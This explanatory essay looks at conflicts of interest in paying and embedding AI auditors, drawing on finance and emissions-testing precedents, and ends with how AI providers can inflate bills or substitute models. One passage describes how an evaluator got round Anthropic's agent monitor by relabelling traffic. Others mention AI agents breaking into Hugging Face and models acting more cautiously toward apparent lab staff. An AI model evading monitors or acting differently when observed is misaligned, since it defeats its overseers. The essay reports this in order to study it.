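The Gujarat researchers assigned auditors at random, but the evidence from finance comes from a change that a company made for its own reasons. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and once earned their money by selling those grades to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, or "issuers", in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

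When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year at the time. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise, because the researchers measured it against Moody's ratings. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the issuer was likely to pay a large fee or had weak credit.

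A higher rating may still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that, after the same switch, agencies that charged issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings went with higher later profits for the borrowers. A borrower may show an agency under contract confidential information that it would not give to an outsider. S&P may therefore have been too harsh before 1974. Jiang and colleagues' findings do not rule this out, since confidential information is probably most useful for the weaker borrowers whose ratings rose.

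Repeat business is harder to defend on these grounds. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer agency relationships got better ratings but did not default less often than comparable firms. If the better ratings reflected only what agencies had learned about these firms over time, defaults should have been lower. Investors seem to have noticed this mismatch, because they paid less for the firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

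In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would collect payment for their ratings up front. Such a rule stops an issuer from withholding the fee over a disappointing grade, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. Likewise, an AI company that paid its evaluator's whole fee in advance couldn't withhold payment over a bad finding, but it could hire a different evaluator for the next audit.

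### Car inspections and the trouble with competition

A fixed fee does not solve the problem either if clients can choose their auditor. New York State sets the price that private garages charge for vehicle emissions tests, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of just under 0.1 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

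The garages were not located at random, so areas with many of them might have had cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, then looked for cases where the pressure to please customers should be weak. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and nearby competitors did not make them more lenient. Competition also did not help luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It had little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, which were harder to pass by manipulating the test. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded the most. All four results are hard to explain unless competition made garages more lenient.

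Competition among the garages improved the service for drivers, who wanted a pass. Those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. A proposed market for AI auditors could also reward leniency. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, proposes that licensed firms compete to verify AI systems, though it says a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. The garages' experience supports that caution, because a company that needs a pass to sell its product has more reason to look for a lenient examiner than one that could do without the certificate.

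A single licensed auditor would prevent shopping around, but it would create problems such as higher prices and no other auditor to use if its work is poor. Another option is to keep several firms but not let the auditee choose among them, as in Gujarat.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the sale of other services

The emissions test was a small part of what a New York garage could earn from a driver. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year. Accounting firms in the 1990s also earned a growing share of their income from services other than auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

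Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and Andersen approved its accounts. The company went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm's clients had left and its audit business had collapsed.

Leniency toward Enron seems to have been a bad risk for Andersen, since Enron supplied well under 1% of its worldwide revenue and the firm could lose its entire business. One explanation is that Andersen's partners thought exposure very unlikely. Another is that the potential gains and losses fell on different people. Enron was a hugely important client for the Houston partners who handled it, while the eventual loss fell on tens of thousands of employees elsewhere. A large penalty for an audit firm may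 do little to deter a partner who expects to bear only a small part of it.

Enron paid Andersen $25 million a year for its audit, and Andersen had reason to protect that income even without consulting fees. The case therefore does not prove that consulting fees corrupt audits. But the other work roughly doubled what Andersen stood to lose, and it could leave the firm reviewing its own work.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors of public companies may no longer sell their audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal audits. They need advance approval for other services, such as tax advice. The Act moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent board members, and it created an audit regulator, the PCAOB. Three former chairmen of the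 US Securities and Exchange Commission supported also requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but, as Duflo and colleagues note, this rule did not become law.

Under these reforms, the audited company still pays the auditor. In the earlier example, if half of the client's $2 million is for consulting, a ban on consulting cuts the average cost of honesty from $1 million to $500,000, which is still more than the $400,000 that leniency costs. The ban would have to be combined with backchecks or a larger penalty to make honesty cost less than leniency.

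AI evaluators can have similar sidelines. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four outside assessors for its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but the hope of a sale on that scale could influence an evaluator far more than any audit fee, and a ban on consulting would not address it. A rule for AI auditors would also have to cover shares, takeover talks and other business deals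 with the auditee.

### Other possible payers

**Customers** have the most to gain from an accurate audit of their bills. But the developer with the chess games lost an estimated $284 to the suspected overcount, too little to justify hiring an auditor. Other customers could also have used the findings for free. In practice, large business customers or an association would have to pay. These funders would gain influence over what the auditor examined, and would probably care more about prices and reliability than about harm to people who never use the service.

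Customers do not always want a strict auditor. Investors pay the rating agency Egan-Jones, but Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli attributes this to financial rules that require investors to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings. A better rating lets them buy a risky, high-yielding bond while holding less capital against it. If the law allowed banks to use only certified AI models, a bank that had already built its systems around one model would have a similar reason to hope for a lenient audit.

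**Insurers** lose money when they underestimate a risk they cover, so they have a direct interest in accuracy. An auditor working for an insurer would look closely at whatever could lead to a claim. Harms that never lead to one would get much less attention, as in AIUC's scheme. An insurer with $1 billion in assets has little financial reason to distinguish a $10 billion catastrophe from a $100 billion one, because it cannot pay out more than it has. An insurer's sales department may also press for an easy audit to win a customer.

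**An industry levy** would collect money from every developer and pay auditors from a common fund. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for pooled funding, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. A levy keeps the cost on the industry but breaks the link between a company's payment and its auditor. Whoever sets the levy and manages the fund gains influence instead. A handful of frontier developers would probably supply most of the money, and they might jointly push for a smaller fund or friendlier managers. Legislators could make this harder by setting each company's share by formula, perhaps as a percentage of revenue, so that no company can reduce its payment after a bad report. The central fund in Gujarat is an encouraging but limited precedent. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a fund stays independent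 when the audited companies pay into it.

Philanthropy already funds much of the work on AI evaluation. Donors don't have to pass an audit themselves, but they have investments and opinions that could influence the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations. It repeatedly finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also give to charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies paid for the inspection of those companies through a charity. METR, an AI evaluator, tests for conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, and Bak-Coleman thinks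 many outsiders would.

This is a good argument about public confidence, but the links do not show that any donor has changed a finding. It is also unclear which way donors would push. Someone with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report. But many of the same donors belong to or support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and regards advanced AI as a serious danger, so they might prefer an alarming one. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have already attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the movement. Evaluators could reduce both suspicions by publishing their donors' AI investments and limiting how much of the budget any one donor supplies.

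**The state** can pay an auditor that has no clients to lose, and taxpayers can reasonably expect to know whether AI systems are safe. But ministers then gain influence over the auditor through budgets and appointments. A government that buys AI for its armed forces, or wants its own country's companies to beat foreign rivals, may not want the auditor to find problems with those systems or companies. A government in a dispute with a developer may want it to find them. Public money also doesn't guarantee good inspections. Gujarat's court introduced private auditors because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing, and most US states that require emissions tests leave them to private garages in the hope of lower costs and better service.

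### Free access and computing credits

An AI company can also compensate its evaluator in kind. Testing a large model can take a great deal of computing power, which the developer can supply free of charge. For its work at OpenAI, Apollo Research gets access to unreleased models and training data, along with the tools and computing power it needs for its own tests. METR has in the past declined payment for its evaluations but accepted free model access and computing credits.

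Some of the access a developer provides is necessary for the audit, just as an accountant needs to see a client's books. But credits that the evaluator may spend on its other research are a gift. An evaluator that would otherwise have to buy $2 million of computing power has as much to lose as one with a $2 million contract. Early access to a new model can also be valuable, because it brings publicity, attracts staff and impresses donors. It may be harder to replace than a fee, because an evaluator can look for another funder, but only the developer can provide its unreleased models.

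Auditors and developers could treat these benefits as they would treat cash. The auditor would publish the value of all credits at list prices and use them only for the audit. The developer would promise access for the whole term of the audit, whatever the interim findings. Better still, a common fund would buy the computing power, and the developer would supply only what the fund couldn't get elsewhere.

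### What speaks for letting the audited company pay

The practice of companies paying their own auditors has survived many scandals, partly because companies like it and partly because it can be set up quickly. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. About two months later, OpenAI had agreements with four of them, although Mowshowitz points out that the agreements provide less access than Altman had promised. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes a first pilot lasting six weeks. OpenAI could arrange all this by contract, whereas a compulsory levy or a new state inspectorate would have needed legislation first, and AI models may change several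 times before a legislature acts.

Companies also know their own systems and can look for auditors with the right skills. A contract can protect trade secrets, which makes it easier for companies to share them with the auditor. Evidence that ratings became more informative after issuers began to pay suggests that this benefit can be substantial. It also seems fair for a company to pay for checking a risk it creates, because if taxpayers or donors pay, they subsidise the developer.

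The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a US think tank's defence of the issuer-pays model, adds that the alternatives may be no better. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. The agencies had therefore ranked the bonds in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating nearly all of them too generously. An investor comparing two bonds can tolerate that to some extent. But a certificate for an AI system is usually only a pass or a fail, so an auditor that ranks every system correctly can still approve a dangerous one if its passing standard is too low.

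Most of these advantages depend on the company's money, cooperation or knowledge, and few require it to choose its own auditor. The proposals differ on whether it should. According to Fathom, OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors. Fathom considers this the weakest of the main plans and would prefer auditors to be licensed by the government and subject to rules on financial independence. The White House accord also lets AI companies hire their own auditors. A developer could instead pay a fixed fee into a fund, and an outside body could pick the auditor from a list of approved firms, which it could draw up in advance to keep the process fast. To preserve expertise, the body could appoint an auditor for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where learning a client's business takes a long time.

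An outside body would find it harder to assign auditors at random for AI than in Gujarat, because fewer are qualified. More than thirty audit firms worked in the Indian experiment each year, and any of them could measure smoke and waste water. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, and for some questions there may be only one or two qualified evaluators in the world. Until there are more, the outside body could still set the fee, prevent the developer from dismissing the auditor, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

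## Staff ties, access to the company and the right to publish

An auditor paid a guaranteed fee from a common fund could still have reasons to please a company. The auditor may own stock in the company, hope to work there, be married to an employee or have a similar outlook. An auditor who needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

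### Shares, jobs and disclosure

Shares are the easiest tie to deal with, because people can sell them or stay out of the audit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research promises to keep anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo charges the companies it evaluates a market price, but it turns down grants and investments from them and fees that depend on the result. METR is stricter about money. It declines payment and also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

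Future jobs are a harder problem, because an auditor who hopes to join a company next year has nothing to disclose yet. Regulated industries address this with waiting periods. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top finance job at a client. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would also require people who leave a developer to wait before auditing it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that evaluators should also wait before joining one of the developer's competitors. Developers have their own reason to accept this rule, because it would protect their trade secrets. But all these waiting periods make it harder to recruit people who could work for a developer instead.

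Disclosure is a less burdensome option. Before taking on a client and every year afterward, US audit firms must describe in writing all relationships that people might reasonably think affect their independence. AI auditors could publish the same information in a register that lists each evaluator's past employers and shareholdings. Brundage and colleagues propose combining disclosure with standard terms of engagement, so that a company could not seek out the auditor who accepts the weakest contract. Developers now usually negotiate each contract separately, and the public rarely sees the terms.

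The AI Evaluator Forum, the association of research organisations whose members' donors Bak-Coleman traced, has begun to write common rules, starting with a standard called AEF-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one to follow. A fuller standard would settle, for example, when companies should tell auditors how they trained a model and whether auditors should work on company laptops. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a think tank whose staff helped to write AEF-1. AVERI's donors include AIUC, which sells AI certificates and insurance, and some non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, although no donor supplies most of its money. AVERI does not plan to become a regular auditor, but its ties still matter if it helps to write the rules for auditors.

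The Forum has also set minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. As Charnock and colleagues report them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the outcome. "Significant" is vague enough that it might cover Apollo's contract with OpenAI and METR's free tokens.

### The dispute over METR's ties

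In September 2026, METR's own ties became a public issue. That summer, it had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Critics objected to these links and to some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the established evaluators were too close to the leading AI companies to police them.

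METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to testing what models can do.

The reply about funding doesn't address the marriage, since a spouse's career can influence an investigator who has never received money from the company. The reply about dates is better but incomplete. Board appointments usually take time to arrange, so outsiders would learn more from knowing when Christiano and OpenAI began to talk. But nothing in the dispute shows that the marriage changed a finding. Redwood Research also took part in the investigation, which offers some protection, though less if its staff move in the same circles.

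The field is small, which explains why such ties exist but doesn't make them harmless. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical and undesirable to take the simplest remedy and exclude everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer, because so few people have the right expertise. They would rely mainly on disclosing and managing conflicts. When the tie is a marriage, the investigator could contribute expertise while a colleague without the tie decides on the conclusions. A rule that covers only financial interests, like Apollo's, might not apply to a spouse's seat on a nonprofit board.

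The critics have interests too, because an AI executive may prefer an evaluator who finds less. The alternatives would bring other ties. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Those reviewers would be competent and would not want to please the auditee, but they would have strong reasons to find fault and to learn what they could about a competitor's models.

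A shared outlook is harder to manage than a marriage because a cooling-off period doesn't change what people believe. An audit body can hire people who disagree with one another and publish their disagreements. METR did this to a small extent in a later assessment of Anthropic, which attributed its main estimate to most of the staff who worked on it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

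### How much access a conclusion needs

Even an auditor with no ties to a company depends on it for evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit's conclusions depend on the company's honesty.

They describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. AAL-4 is so difficult because a company that runs all the servers could show its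 auditors one system and use another.

Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include access to the inner workings of models and how the company trained them. To protect secrets, a company might show some material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. If the developer's own model writes the summary, though, the auditor is again relying on the audited company's tools.

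METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 shows what deeper access can add. For three weeks, one METR employee tried to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the system watched only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so the monitors ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who had only read the monitoring policy or tested the model from outside would probably have missed it.

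However, being on site is not enough for a full review. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, instead of the planned two, but could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than the team could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

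On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. He wanted the industry to slow down, and the evaluators would check that it had. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

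By mid-October a METR team had started work under these terms. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a team of six people with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. This is a good argument for embedding, since staff can explain which documents matter and how a system differs from its description. Embedded evaluators can also follow up a surprising result without negotiating a new contract. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that invites evaluators only occasionally can choose times when it expects good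 results.

Chiodo thinks Amodei's plan is "extremely naive", because evaluators who have a badge and a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks come to see its employees as friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

Evidence from factory audits supports rotating evaluators. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the same factory before. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff for months has far more opportunity to make friends than a factory auditor on a return visit. But less experienced and less well trained teams also reported fewer violations, so a company that replaced an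 experienced evaluator with a novice could lose more than it gained. Experience matters a great deal at an AI developer, where an evaluator who does not know the infrastructure may overlook a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring.

Since the finding concerns individual auditors, one compromise is to keep the same audit organisation but change the people it sends. Charnock and colleagues recommend this rotation, but note that it needs enough evaluators. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, excluding its leadership. A team of six would be about a quarter of them, and other frontier developers may want teams too. Where rotation is impossible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the auditors' co-workers outside the company regularly review the findings. These reviewers would lack some of the context, but would be less likely to have befriended the company's staff.

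Other industries keep inspectors on site for long periods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and the federal bank regulator has a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation, so the company could end the arrangement or quietly become less helpful if it disliked the findings. Amodei's commitment to "ongoing access" reduces the risk that the arrangement ends. To limit the risk that a company becomes less helpful, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, and that the company should have to tell them the reason.

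Embedding may also change what the evaluators observe. Employees may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. The models may behave differently too. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. An evaluator who tests a model from a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Testing under several identities would help detect this.

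The flaw that METR found in three weeks is solid evidence that inside access is worth having. There is a real risk that the company will capture the auditor, but this is fairly easy to remedy, while an auditor who stays outside the company has no comparable way to make up for missing evidence.

### Permission to publish

If an auditor needs the audited company's permission to publish, the company controls whether the public sees the findings. Even if the company never refuses, the auditor has a reason to write a milder report, knowing that a harsh one might not be published.

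METR worked on such terms until recently. When it reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes after the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR published the terms with the review, and a veto might have kept both from being published.

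The embedded team formally has more freedom to publish. According to the Japanese report, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. But Amodei reserved a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, while ruling out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts out by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, since a report that explained exactly how to evade Anthropic's monitors would be dangerous to publish. Edwards objects that commercial and political interests will determine what gets redacted. That is harder to dismiss, because "proprietary" can describe almost anything a company knows about itself.

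Legal threats can silence an auditor as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and that contracts preserve any right the evaluators have to act as whistleblowers. Developers may share less with auditors if they fear having to hand over the audit report in court, as the bank Capital One had to do with a security consultant's report after a data breach. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication and so, in effect, restore its veto.

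### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the first large assessment under the newer terms, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

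METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This is broader, at least on its face, than the categories Amodei had named. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used a table to show which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

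METR still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Readers can judge how firm this conclusion is from the published figures. Scores on an index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

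A reader can therefore reach "about twice as fast" without the redacted evidence, but must still rely on Anthropic, because the index is the company's own version of one developed by the research group Epoch AI. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was.

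Readers have less evidence about what is causing the acceleration and what will come next. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. These conclusions require the most judgement, and they matter most to anyone deciding whether to slow AI development.

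With its access, METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but said these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this awkward disagreement despite the redactions.

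It is harder to tell why Anthropic removed so much. Details of how AI speeds up research are commercially valuable, and they could also help rivals move faster, which would be bad for safety if it intensified a race. Either concern would lead Anthropic to cut the same passages, so readers can't infer the motive from the cuts. METR attributed the stated reason to Anthropic and did not vouch for it.

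The earlier review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, appeared without redactions, while the later one had most of its key evidence redacted. This doesn't mean the old terms were better, because Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's risk report, whereas the embedded team had seen far more secrets. Deeper access lets auditors reach better-informed conclusions, but it also increases the share of the evidence that the public may never see.

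Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) why this is a particular problem for AI. Accountants can keep a client's books confidential because the profession largely agrees on how to read them. There is no such agreement on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop methods for measuring this risk. METR, for example, reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the same material differently, but the redactions prevent anyone from trying. A billing auditor doesn't have this problem with token counts, because it can publish the total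 and the method while keeping every customer's data private.

### Rules for redaction

Companies and auditors can divide control over a report in several ways.

| Rule | What readers gain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company may veto the report or cut any part | A report, if the company likes it | The company can bury a bad finding |
| The company may cut any non-public information, but the auditor states whether its findings depend on it | They know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence | The company alone decides how much to hide |
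| The company may cut only agreed kinds of sensitive information, and the auditor states whether the cuts matter | They see more of the evidence | The company can call awkward evidence commercially sensitive |
| The auditor also gives the full report to the company's board or a regulator | Someone besides the auditor and the managers has seen everything | The public still can't check the evidence |

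METR's recent assessments of Anthropic follow the second rule. Charnock and colleagues recommend the third, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would see each report before publication and could correct factual errors or publish a reply, but the auditor would decide the final text. Brundage and colleagues favour giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator is a better recipient than a board, which has much the same commercial interest in secrecy as the executives.

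These rules leave open who settles a dispute over whether a passage is sensitive. The company and the auditor could agree in advance on a third person, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, to read the disputed passages and decide. Redactions could also expire on a fixed date. Information that would help a competitor this year may be common knowledge in two years, and restoring the text would let outsiders check the auditor's judgement, though only after a delay.

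The auditor's statement about redactions is the easiest of these safeguards to provide, but it can be ambiguous. "The redactions do not change our conclusion" can mean that the missing evidence was unimportant, or that the auditor stands by the conclusion even though readers could not reach it from what remains. An auditor could avoid the ambiguity by giving two conclusions, one from all the evidence and one from the published evidence alone. Any difference between them would show readers how much they are taking on trust.

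The statement should also cover evidence that the company left out rather than redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the unpublished tests and staff survey. A company that must explain every redaction but not its omissions would have a reason to omit material instead of redacting it.

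## Checking what an AI service bills for and which model it runs

A billing auditor can publish its totals and method without revealing anyone's secrets, but it first needs a count it can trust. The customer of an AI service sees only the request, the answer and the bill. This makes two abuses possible, which Sun and colleagues call quantity inflation (overstating the work done) and quality downgrade (using something cheaper than promised).

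AI agents call other programs, such as web search, and other models, and customers often pay for these calls as well as for tokens. A provider could overstate the number of calls, or charge for a live web search but use old, stored results.

### What a provider could gain

The profit formula in the first section left out calls to tools. Sun and colleagues' full version includes them. As before, $T$ and $\hat{T}$ are the tokens used and reported, and $q$ and $\check{q}$ the promised and actual value of each. Let $C$, $\hat{C}$, $r$ and $\check{r}$ be the same four quantities for calls. The provider's extra profit is

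$$P = (\hat{T}q + \hat{C}r) - (T\check{q} + C\check{r}).$$

The first bracket is what the customer pays, and the second is what the service was worth. Take a bill with no calls. The service uses 1.0 million tokens, the provider bills for 1.2 million at $10 per million, and the model that runs is worth $4 per million. The customer pays $12 for $4 worth of service, so the provider gains $8:

$$P = (1.2 - 1.0) \times 10 + 1.0 \times (10 - 4) = 2 + 6 = 8.$$

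Overstating the token count earns the provider $2, and substituting a different model earns it $6. An auditor who corrected only the token count would leave the customer with three quarters of the loss.

A flat price per answer would remove the provider's reason to overstate token counts, but it would strengthen the incentive to use fewer tokens and a cheaper model, because the customer would pay the same either way.

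The formula models an incentive and does not show that any named provider cheats. Sun and colleagues attribute the danger to the profit motive and secrecy, not to malice. A provider can also switch models for innocent reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a busy service that sends some requests to a different version of the model, though the customer still does not get what the provider advertised.

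*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found direct evidence of model substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers matched the characteristic patterns of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. The reseller may have cheated its customers or been cheated by its own supplier, and neither would be evidence against OpenAI. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to model providers. That study found silent substitution and bills that were off by up to 62.8%.

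### Judging from the answers alone

The cheapest kind of audit is to buy the service as an ordinary customer and study its answers. It needs no permission, and the provider may never know. Cai and colleagues tested several versions of this method and found that most can detect only crude model substitutions.

Asking a model what it is can reveal its family at best, and a provider can instruct the model to give another name. When the researchers asked about a model's size or numerical precision, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. Writing style is more informative. In earlier research, software trained to recognize models' styles could tell them apart about 98% of the time and distinguish larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time.

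But a provider can also save money through quantisation, which means storing the same model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Cai and colleagues trained similar software on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. It could distinguish the full-precision version from the quantised one only about half the time, no better than chance. Exam scores were little more useful for telling the versions apart. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge at full precision and 77.8% when quantised.

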